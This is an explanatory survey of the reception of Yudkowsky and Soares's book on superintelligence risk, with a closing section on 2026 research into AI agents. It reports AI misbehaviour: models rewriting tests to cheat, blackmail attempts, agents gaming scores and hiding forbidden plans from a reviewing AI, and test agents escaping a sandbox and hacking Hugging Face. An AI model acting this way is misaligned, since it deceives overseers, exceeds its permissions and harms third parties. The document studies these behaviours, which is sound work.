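*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025. By 5 October it was on the New York Times bestseller lists for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-book nonfiction. The New Yorker listed it among the year's best books so far. In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear and its conclusions hard to accept, and said anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments. Other reviewers attacked its reasoning, its prose or its authors.

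### Endorsements

The book's website collects the endorsements in *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some endorsers accept the book's conclusion, including Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, who says the authors make a compelling case that AGI will almost certainly lead to human annihilation. The actor Stephen Fry wants to stand over every political and corporate leader in the world until they have read the book.

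Others recommend the book without endorsing the claim in its title. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, praises its account of the risks that highly advanced AI "could pose". The computer security expert Bruce Schneier says both sceptics and believers need to understand the arguments. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, says readers don't have to agree with the prediction or the remedies. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction, but allows that he may be failing to imagine it. The actor Patton Oswalt says it's too late to stop AI, though the book says it isn't.

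Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, agrees that the current path is extremely dangerous. But in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Shear says he disagrees "quite strongly" with Yudkowsky. He would avoid giving a superintelligence a fixed goal, but admits it is hard to say what that means in practice. Yudkowsky replies that an AI whose preferences could change inconsistently would be in conflict with its future self, and would rewrite itself to be more consistent.

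The endorsements are good evidence that serious people think the subject deserves attention. They are much weaker evidence about how likely extinction is, since several of the endorsers reject or avoid the book's estimate and few of them study AI.

### Complaints about the writing

Reviewers disagreed about whether the book was well written. New Scientist's Jacob Aron, who rejected its argument, called it extremely readable. Shakeel Hashim, who accepted much of the argument, called it a chore in *Book Review*, his piece for the AI publication Transformer. He objected to smug, tortured sentences, and to the book spending five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl while not properly explaining chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem) or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). His last complaint concerns substance as well as style, because readers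 who don't know these terms can't judge the evidence.

In The New York Times, Stephen Marche criticized the book's manner. To him it resembled a manual for Scientologists, and he found it as tiresome as the company of students taking magic mushrooms for the first time. According to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, the review also claimed that the book fails to define "superintelligence" and "intelligence". Adler replied that the definitions are on pages 4 and 20.

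In a Washington Post review excerpted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, Grace Byron says that the book has too many fables and that its instructions are vague, and she compares it to a letter from "two aggrieved patriarchs". The charge of vagueness is hard to reconcile with a proposed limit of eight advanced GPUs or the draft treaty on the book's website.

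In *The end is nigh*, a review for The Spectator, Ball (2025) says the book's parables have the depth of a school play about road safety. He notes that in story after story, a sceptic scoffs at a wiser, more alarmed character and then dies horribly. Ball is joking about style, but he has a fair point, because the writer of a parable decides who turns out to be right. A parable can therefore explain a claim without giving readers a reason to believe it.

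The most personal review was Gareth Watkins's *The guru of the AI apocalypse* in the New Statesman. Watkins (2025) discusses Yudkowsky's fan fiction, his admirers and the death of his brother in 2004, and concludes that Yudkowsky's true subject is the fear of death. Watkins also says he can't tell readers whether AI will one day kill us all, so even if he is right about Yudkowsky's motives, he gives little reason to doubt the book's conclusion. He comes closest when he complains that Sable, the AI in the book's story, is supposed to be inhuman but wants to go on existing. He doesn't mention instrumental convergence, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument for why an inhuman AI would want this.

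### Objections to the argument and the evidence

Ball also objected to the book's argument. He thought it explained well how current models work and how little anyone understands them, then went straight to an AI that could easily kill everyone. It skipped, he thought, how we would get from one to the other, why safeguards would have to fail, and why the AI would necessarily kill us. The book does argue for the last two, so Ball's complaint about them amounts to saying that its arguments are too thin. His objection about the first is stronger. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence because companies have strong incentives to build it, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics forbids it. These are reasons to think that somebody may build it, but they don't show what people will learn along the way.

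Hashim accepted that a superintelligence might have strange goals but did not see why those goals would lead to extermination. He noted that humans keep monkeys around even though getting rid of them might suit us better. A commenter replied that the side effects of human activity endanger more than half of primate species, so their survival is little evidence of human restraint. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a superintelligence to be kind, but it is a weaker defence of the book's claim that everyone would die, since most of those species still exist.

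In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the journalist Kelsey Piper agreed with the book's argument that an AI could kill people without hating them. It might want the oxygen for something else, produce a great deal of waste heat, or make sure nobody built a rival AI.

In "If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?", the economist Robin Hanson replied that the argument proves too much. He doubted that an AI's training is no guide to what it will want later. He also doubted that all human influence has to come early, because there might be a long period in which people respond to AIs' behaviour and reward what they like. Mowshowitz, who would himself add "probably" to the book's title, answered that the book never makes the first claim so strongly, and that people's influence would fall quickly once AI was superhuman enough. The disagreement about the timing of human influence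 matters more, because a long period of correction would greatly weaken the argument about the first critical try.

Two critics made nearly opposite complaints about the book's evidence. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker called the authors earnest but "just wrong", and said they had failed to make an evidence-based scientific case. Hashim thought the evidence existed but that they had used too little of it. The same commenter pointed him to the book's online resources, which include more recent experiments. Piper had looked there too, and found it exasperating to search the notes for missing steps in the argument. Piper mentions AIs that have tried to blackmail people, and one that passed on its preference for a particular animal to another AI through what looked like a plain list of numbers. These examples support the claim that developers don't fully control their systems, but they don't settle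 what a superintelligence would do.

Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, explains why neither side seemed to persuade the other. She compares the dispute to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. Each side fits new facts into its own story, and the rival story is that AI is a normal technology like electricity, to which society will adapt. Soares objected even to her use of the word "risk", saying that nobody discusses "gravity risk" when a car is careening toward a cliff. His comparison assumes the cliff is there, which the other side disputes. Calling a position a worldview doesn't refute it either, and the individual claims still have to be checked.

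### Kraus's three questions

Kraus did the most to check the book's arguments. In his review for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he writes that the case for doom depends on three questions the book leaves open.

1. How hard is it to achieve alignment?
2. Would misaligned AI actually succeed in overthrowing humanity?
3. What will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI?

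The book compares alignment with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. A probe's defects may appear only after launch, a reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and a security system must withstand an intelligent attacker. Kraus thinks such comparisons are informative but risky for a technology without a clear precedent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue online that superintelligence is harder to handle than nuclear weapons because it can copy and improve itself. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons descend from explosives that were already lethal, while the ancestors of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. His comparison is no more decisive than theirs, since the assistants may have been harmless only because they were weak, but he is arguing only that the question is open.

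Kraus's second question comes from the difference between intelligence and power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get around slow laboratory work by simulating experiments, learning more from existing data and using its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up research, but he thinks microscopic self-replicating factories might still be hard to invent, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

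Kraus's third question is about Sable's world, which hardly changes as AI improves. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and there are no meaningful regulations. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. A plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. Kraus finds all this implausible, and expects job losses, scams and autonomous weapons to alarm people long before then. Yudkowsky and Soares reply online that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", a claim Kraus says would need a book of its own.

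This is in some tension with Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, which asks governments to respond more firmly to AI than to almost anything before it. They could say that this is why they want a ban before the shock comes. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky was premature in giving a journalist a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, but he doesn't think sceptics can declare victory, because even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

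### A better ChatGPT

Piper came closest to the old argument about tool AI. She found two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that honestly answers questions and has no long-term goals beyond that. The other is that there is no point in waiting for more warning signs.

Piper accepts that a superintelligence with its own goals could defeat us, and says our plans for containing it are like five-year-olds' plans to steal cookies. But she says most people who disagree with the book imagine "a much better version of ChatGPT" that helps to cure cancer and invent cheap clean energy, rather than a superintelligence we would have to outwit. This is close to what Karnofsky asked in 2012, and Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is on this point.

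She supplies part of their answer herself. Even to answer a question, an AI sometimes has to plan research, carry it out and deal with errors, and companies want "AI employees" that can act independently. That explains why developers won't stop at a better ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that stopping there is impossible, because a system can plan how to answer one question without wanting anything once it has answered.

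Neither Piper nor Kraus asks whether an AI too weak to kill everyone could stop someone else from building a lethal one. Kraus discusses the more modest help that weaker AIs could give as research assistants and as monitors of stronger ones. Ball, Watkins and Hashim don't discuss limited AI as an alternative. These omissions are partly due to the book, which no longer presents the pivotal act as the test of whether an AI is useful.

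Several other writers asked how soon superintelligence would arrive. The columnist Matthew Yglesias doubted that it was imminent but agreed that releasing a superintelligence at the present level of understanding would be profoundly dangerous. Ian Leslie of The Observer was not convinced that it was coming soon or that it would probably kill us. Piper bet that current projects would produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects and far from it in others. These doubts about timing don't contradict the book's title, which is about what happens *if* anyone builds superintelligence, but they do affect how urgent a treaty is.

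Piper thought the weakest part of the book was its suggestion that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a Swiss article on the book, says the argument doesn't need a sudden jump, because AI that improves step by step will still overtake humans in the end.

### The proposed ban

The book's proposals put off some readers who accepted the danger. Yglesias didn't find them persuasive, and Steven Levy, in Wired, thought them even less likely than "the idea that software will murder us all". Hashim said the book spends too little time on why policymakers should choose these measures over others. He also said its talk of bombing data centres is needlessly shocking, since every international agreement is implicitly backed by force.

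Ball thought the plan might start a nuclear war that destroyed humanity before AI could. He doubted that the great powers would trust one another to keep to it, or that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research. The draft treaty partly addresses this by making force a last resort, but it can't make China trust the United States. Ball's objection to the plan is strong, but the danger could be just as great even if the plan is unworkable. The Spectator had itself published the opposite view less than a month earlier, when Paul Wood called on governments to stop superintelligence.

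Becker's political objection was that people who predict doom serve the same interests as people who promise salvation. Russell Johnson develops this objection in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, using the example of a Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon's Alexa+ repeatedly kills the actor Chris Hemsworth. He argues that frightening stories make AI seem powerful and worth owning. There is some history behind this, since Hashim recounts that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to their first major backer, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman credited him with doing more than anyone to accelerate AGI. But a warning can have bad effects and still be true, and it is hard to see how a worldwide ban would serve the companies it would shut down.

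Piper wasn't optimistic that the world would agree to a ban without proof that superintelligence was possible, close and uncontrollable. She still thought no company should be building it. She wrote that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, people wouldn't spend much time asking whether the company was exaggerating.

### Public influence

The book attracted interest from people who agree on little else. In a September 2026 anniversary post about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its authors and a colleague list praise from the television host Whoopi Goldberg, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Soares discussed the book with The American Conservative's *TAC Right Now* and also made his case in Zeteo, a left-leaning outlet. His essay there, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), was one of a pair, with a reply by the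 technology critic Paris Marx to follow the next day. A reviewer for the magazine Arc strongly rejected the authors' transhumanism, the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits, but thought dismissing them would be a mistake.

The book was still being reviewed in 2026, when Mark Huntington, a doctor, wrote about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the journal Family Medicine. A Spanish translation also appeared, and El Español's sympathetic review, *Si alguien la crea, todos moriremos* (2026), read the book as a warning more than a prediction. It described the book's emphatic conclusion as the 2023 public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That seems much milder than the message in the book's title. Prosenjit Datta, reviewing the book for India's Business Standard, noted that Yudkowsky and Soares signed the statement but considered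 it a severe understatement.

In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. This is evidence that it reached lawmakers, but not that it changed anyone's vote. The book's effect on later politics is hard to separate from that of events, because by its first anniversary AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and politicians had reasons to worry about AI whether or not they had read the book.

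## How AI safety researchers and philosophers received the book

Most reviewers who work on AI safety already believed that superintelligence might take over the world. They objected to the book's claims that it almost certainly would and that nothing short of a worldwide halt would help much. Many of them expect that AIs still too weak to take over will improve people's chances against later ones that could.

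### Gradual progress

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier says the book's case depends on fast takeoff, a sharp jump from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is better. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this dooms us only if today's AIs are so different from a superintelligence that studying them teaches us nothing. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects more than one try. Christiano had made a similar objection in 2022. Collier complains that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends it.

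Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Collier says it has already spent plenty of time there. Jeffrey Ladish thinks she misrepresented the book but agrees with her about this prediction. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he says that agents not yet strongly superhuman might therefore help with alignment research. Mowshowitz expects the period with such agents to last years, not decades, but says even months could be valuable if people used them well.

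Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He says the book's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their story to show this. Sable, the AI in the story, can't improve itself much until long after it has disempowered humanity. Harms adds that continuous progress doesn't have to be slow. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years, extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion.

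He compares the single try to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have just noticed. Engineers know a lot about spacecraft, but they would get only one chance. If a weaker AI tried to take over and failed, people would learn something, but they still wouldn't have worked with an AI strong enough to succeed. On Harms's reading, Yudkowsky thinks current alignment research is relevant but insufficient.

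The comparison supports the claim that there will be a first critical try, but not that it will fail. Engineers who had practised on harmless asteroids might well succeed on their only attempt at a dangerous one.

Replying in the comments, Collier conceded that she had been wrong to describe the book as depending on an intelligence explosion. But she said the story still needs a radical break between Sable and earlier AIs, because Sable acquires overnight both the ability and the desire to escape. A commenter answered that only the degree of ability is new, since existing models already rewrite tests to cheat at coding. Collier then asked why, if Sable is only a stronger version of those models, studying their failures wouldn't help people contain it. An answer has to explain what would change between those models and Sable. Harms suggests that an AI may turn on people only once it can win,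 a possibility a commenter had also raised against Christiano. He thinks it is hard to say whether the first dangerous AI will resemble current ones.

Collier also argues that no level of intelligence is enough by itself to take over the world, because success also depends on the defenders. Biologists told her they doubted that an AI could develop the biotechnology in MIRI's stories without many slow experiments. If she is right, the lethal level L can change as defences change. Suppose L is 50 on the invented scale used earlier, and the best AI is at 40 and gains five points a year. It will reach L in two years if L stays fixed, or in three years and four months if better defences raise L by two points a year. If they raise L by five points a year, the AI will never reach it.

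Harms could reply that in the first two cases there is still a first time when an AI is strong enough to win. Collier could reply that people would face that moment with more experience. Both would be right, since gradual progress doesn't remove the first critical try but can make success more likely.

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, also criticised the book for relying on a jump in capability, according to Mowshowitz. Bensinger, of MIRI, wrote a rebuttal, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments on it, MacAskill asks how anyone can be so sure that current work is insufficient. He says this work would include research done with the help of AIs close to AGI, perhaps in extra time gained by making deals with misaligned AIs. He sees no case for thinking that only a global moratorium would make a meaningful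 difference.

A commenter asked instead why anyone should be confident that such work is sufficient. MacAskill hadn't said it was; he puts the chance of an AI takeover at 1–10% and wants to lower it by many different means. The commenter doubted that MacAskill's easier measures would get the risk below even 50%. If that were true, it would be a good reason not to rely on them, but the commenter gave no evidence for the figure.

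### What current models show about goals

The book argues that AI will have alien goals because developers grow it instead of designing it. Collier notes that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. She thinks growing AI may even count against the conclusion, since developers train it on human writing, which is full of human values.

She also finds the misbehaviour of current models easy to understand. In her view, chatbots flatter people into dependency because flattery keeps users engaged, which is profitable. The book's example of an alien mind is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replies that jealousy is hardly alien, and that developers have since made such hostility extremely rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. She accepts that the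 developers' methods may fail on more capable AIs, but thinks the book should at least have mentioned them.

Harms doubts that Sydney was jealous in the way a person is, or that it was an agent at all. He says current methods don't work well either, because models still feed users' delusions and quietly disable tests in the code they write. The disabled tests are a more useful example than Sydney's outburst, which isn't evidence of alien goals if Sydney wasn't an agent. A model that disables a test at least behaves as if it wanted a passing result more than working code, though even that is a familiar kind of cheating.

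Harms also reports a recent remark by Yudkowsky, who used to emphasise near misses, such as an AI that valued almost everything people value except music. Yudkowsky now thinks the technology is too crude to come that close. He expects an AI to learn some parts of the intended goal roughly correctly for the situations it trains on, but to want something very different once it has more options.

For example, suppose more encouragement helps a user up to a level of 10 and harms them beyond it, so that a level of x is worth x to the user up to 10, and 20 − x after that. An AI that has learned to value x will look perfectly aligned if it never goes above 10 in training. If it later becomes able to reach 100, it will, leaving the user with −80. Developers can't rule this out from its good behaviour in training. But if its abilities grow gradually, they may notice the harm at 12 and correct it before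 the AI can reach 100.

Some people who study language models closely have become more hopeful. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the pseudonymous writer Janus, who told Yudkowsky that the evidence of the past few years had greatly changed her mind. She now thinks a trained system might try to get its own goals right even if nobody can formally describe how it works. She calls this "grace" because she doesn't understand it. Mowshowitz takes her to mean that this would require unusually careful training, perhaps a better version of what Anthropic did with its model Claude Opus 3. He prefers this to every other technical plan he has seen, but isn't optimistic about it.

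An effect that nobody understands is risky to rely on at the first critical try, but it is also a reason to doubt that failure is nearly certain. Janus thought the examples of alien behaviour on the book's website were tame compared with others she could give. She still thinks current models could turn out well, so their strangeness alone is weak evidence of danger.

MacAskill's review also criticized the comparison with evolution and, as far as Mowshowitz could tell, argued that misaligned AIs might dislike risk and accept something like a salary instead of attempting a takeover. Suppose a salary gives an AI 1 unit of resources, a successful takeover gives it 100 and a failed one gives it nothing. An AI that values each unit equally will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 1%. An AI that values resources by their square root will attempt one only if the chance is above 10%,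 because it values 100 units only 10 times as much as 1. Dislike of risk would therefore deter many AIs that would probably fail, but not one that was almost sure to succeed.

Academic philosophers were also debating whether alignment would succeed. In the journal Philosophy of AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss an "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but spares humanity because people have aligned it. One challenge they raise is that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours. This is close to the book's central claim about goals, though they are not writing about the book. One of their critics defended the story as plausible in the same journal.

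### Expecting AI to do much of the work

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, gives the clearest version of the argument about useful AI. He is an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares. He calls the first two parts of the book the best available explanation of the danger for a general audience, but would probably tell readers to skip the last part. He reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

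1. If anyone built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. People may actually build it in a very different world, where powerful AI has existed for some time and researchers have much more experience with it.
3. These differences don't matter to the outcome.
4. Therefore everyone will die.

Shlegeris is quite sympathetic to the claim about today's world. He rejects the claim that the differences don't matter, and says the book hardly discusses it. He expects the period before superintelligence to offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and thinks most safety work should go into using them. He says the book's short discussion of automated alignment research doesn't answer the most thoughtful plans for it, though he admits hardly any of those plans had been published.

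He thinks AIs well short of the book's superintelligence could be dangerous, which puts L lower and leaves less room for AI that is both useful and passively safe. But he finds the arguments for misalignment much weaker for an AI that is only barely superhuman. He adds that such an AI might kill more people while taking over than a far more intelligent one would, because it might have no other way to succeed.

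Aaron Scher objected in the first comment that expecting the book to answer unpublished plans was too demanding. He agreed with the book that alignment research is still at the alchemy stage. As he described Shlegeris's position, AI assistance would take about three years to move the field from alchemy to the equivalent of a moon landing that works on the first attempt. He wrote that people should find this very crazy at first, but that after some thought he considered it "only moderately crazy".

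AI would have to make researchers about 33 times as fast to do in three years the hundred years of ordinary science that Yudkowsky imagined in 2022. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one. If alignment research sped up by the same amount, three years would yield only nine to fifteen years' work. His forecast makes a sudden arrival of dangerous AI seem less likely, but it also suggests that AI would help less with alignment research.

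All this assumes the job is as hard as a moon landing. Scher himself asked whether Shlegeris thought it was more like flying a blimp on the first try. If it is, much less help would be enough.

Another commenter said he had never heard a realistic account of how things could go well unless the world agreed to hold off on superintelligence for quite a while. He thought people might get lucky and use AI to help reach that agreement, but should try hard not to depend on it. His view leaves open the possibility that an AI too weak to kill everyone could make a real difference.

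Another person told Shlegeris that pausing was the real answer and that he must be working on other plans only because companies were racing. He replied that "pause now" wasn't necessarily what he would want. But he agreed that if most people shared his beliefs, they would handle AI extremely differently, and that the world was making a huge error by not being much more cautious. He looks to AI assistance partly because companies are racing, which he would not have chosen.

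### The scenario and the treaty

Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of disaster below 25%, called the book impressive and was comfortable recommending it to ordinary readers. He disliked the story of Sable. He thought the "parallel scaling" technique came out of nowhere and produced exactly the sudden jump that the authors expect and more moderate researchers don't. He wrote that the authors should have argued for such a jump if they think it is likely. He preferred *AI 2027*, which he had helped with, where misaligned AI gradually gains control of the economy because handing it over makes economic sense.

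Shlegeris made the more practical objection that a company discovering such a technique would probably increase its use in steps, if only for engineering reasons. But he gave this objection little weight because he thought things would probably still end badly if the company were careless.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the story strings together many unlikely events. Five steps that each have a 50% chance of success will all succeed only about 3% of the time. Mowshowitz answered that Sable doesn't need every step to work, because it prepares alternatives. If it had ten independent plans, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 89%. This answer is good if people don't notice the failed attempts. If they do, they may make the remaining plans much less likely to work, and Marcus expected humanity to fight back.

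Alexander thought the proposed treaty made sense if one accepted the book's assumptions, and he didn't doubt that major countries could enforce it once they agreed. He wanted the book to spend less time on how to control GPUs and more on how to persuade governments to agree. He also wished it had said less about attacking data centres, since hostile critics would seize on that.

Collier wrote that mainstream safety organisations see the limit of eight GPUs as impossible to carry out and ruinous for the world economy. Harms replied that missing out on future growth is not the same as becoming poorer. That is true, but it doesn't make the lost growth unimportant.

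MacAskill thought the proposed halt was extremely unlikely to happen and could do harm. In a passage of his review quoted in the LessWrong comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he warned that stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, which could leave more competitors when development resumed. This is a serious problem for a partial halt, but the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would avoid it if every country complied.

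MacAskill also worries that the demand for a ban drives people away from easier measures. He describes a conversation with somebody who takes the risk of AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety. The person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, believed that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's article in TIME was partly responsible. He prefers to try "everything and the kitchen sink", including ways to slow AI down once it begins to automate AI research. He leans towards thinking that slightly faster progress now would be good because it would alert society sooner, but says he often changes his mind.

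One commenter asked how small measures could add up to a delay of several decades, or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. If the risk is already below 10%, MacAskill would not need them to do either. Yudkowsky and Soares think the risk is far higher and that small measures hardly change it, so recommending those measures just because they are popular would make little sense for them.

### What the critics accept

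These critics agree with Yudkowsky and Soares more than readers of the harsher press reviews might have guessed. Even Bensinger underestimated the agreement, at first taking MacAskill to be "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". MacAskill denied this, and also denied opposing government monitoring of computing power. He called the current situation crazy and said it would be extremely valuable to have the option of slowing AI down later.

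Bensinger later admitted to Shlegeris that he had been overconfident, though he still thought the review had played down MacAskill's worries. In their conversation, which he posted in the comments on his reply to MacAskill, he said he now thought they agreed that AI companies are wildly irresponsible, that governments should get very involved, that a slowdown or halt may be necessary, and that AI could be dangerous even if nobody misuses it. He said all this mattered far more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher. Shlegeris answered that the book had deliberately emphasised the stronger claim, so reviewers were entitled to respond to it.

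Other critics made similar concessions. Collier would accept a title that said there was an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. Shlegeris thinks society should require AI developers to show that the probability of extinction is extremely low, and that they are not on track to do so. Marcus agrees that nobody has solved alignment, that superintelligence might come relatively soon, and that the short-term benefits of AI may not be worth the long-term risks. Harms wrote that the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, another critic, "gets the most important part right".

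The physicist Michael Nielsen recommended the book, though he saw significant holes in its central argument. His main worry was that even a superintelligence that obeyed its makers would be destabilising at best and fatal at worst. If so, solving alignment would not be enough to make superintelligence safe to build.

The remaining disagreement about probability is very large. If MacAskill's estimate of 1–10% is right, the world may already meet the 50% standard that Yudkowsky set in *AGI Ruin*. But if a takeover killed everyone, a 5% chance of one would mean about 400 million expected deaths, so someone can reject the book's title and still think companies are taking an intolerable risk.

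## The claim and the AI systems of 2026

Many critics of the book expected AI to help with alignment research before any AI could take over. In 2026, researchers began to measure how much AI agents could help. That year, agents also escaped from their tests and broke into other companies' systems.

### Agents that repair known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults of language models to correct. The faults included deception, power seeking, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about half an hour. A separate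 program then tested the model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent used the results to decide what to try next.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved, which is (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score). A model that goes from 60% to 80% gets 0.5, because it closed half the gap to 100%. The program then multiplied the results for all n benchmarks and took the nth root. Results of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33, but this calculation gives 0, so an agent couldn't succeed while neglecting one benchmark. The program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

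For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, to each propose a method in up to eight hours. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after about six hours on average. But the people submitted their proposals without seeing any scores, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about 3 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 8 points above the method's true value. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They conclude that agents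 can supply promising methods in numbers people can't match, and that people can then refine them.

Another of their experiments is closer to Leike's plan, in which AIs help to align their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version trained on these examples scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%. This is an impressive result for so little work, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

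A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is little reassurance about an agent that did try hard.

A more basic limit is that researchers already knew about all ten faults and had benchmarks for them. If a fault is unknown, or too rare in weak models to have been measured, an agent has no score to improve. Yudkowsky's 2022 list was mostly about faults of that kind. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than ability, because some faults may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and testing for them would take just as long.

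### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on harder questions. They gave agents the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both.

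Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. But the two studies together fit Carlsmith's division of alignment research. The agents did well when they could measure their progress with a number, and badly when they had to judge for themselves what was worth finding out.

Mathematics is an unusual case because a computer can check a proof that no person could have written. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that the book's fictional AI Sable can solve. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* treats the proof as established and reports that Anthropic cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If the proof is correct,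 an AI far too weak to kill everyone has helped solve a problem that had been open for more than 160 years. The proof doesn't help anyone stop a reckless AI project, which was Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to relying on theorem provers.

### AI speeds up AI development

In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own research. The company then estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a higher estimate after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident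 that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

The estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, and that its figure of about 80% for AI's share of the speed-up was also very uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. The public version also omits most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defending the removal on the grounds that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

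METR measured progress in making AI more capable, and nobody has published a comparable figure for alignment research. AI's help with research may therefore be making the problem more urgent. If AI doubles the pace of that progress, the developers in the earlier example would have one year instead of two to use safe and useful AIs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After investigating, METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

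The break-in supports several of Yudkowsky's arguments. The agents sought access to other systems just to get a test result, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. They escaped without persuading a human gatekeeper. They also cooperated, perhaps because they had the same task, although Yudkowsky had thought in 2022 that human-level AIs couldn't make deals with each other. Their cooperation is a bad sign for plans in which AIs check other AIs.

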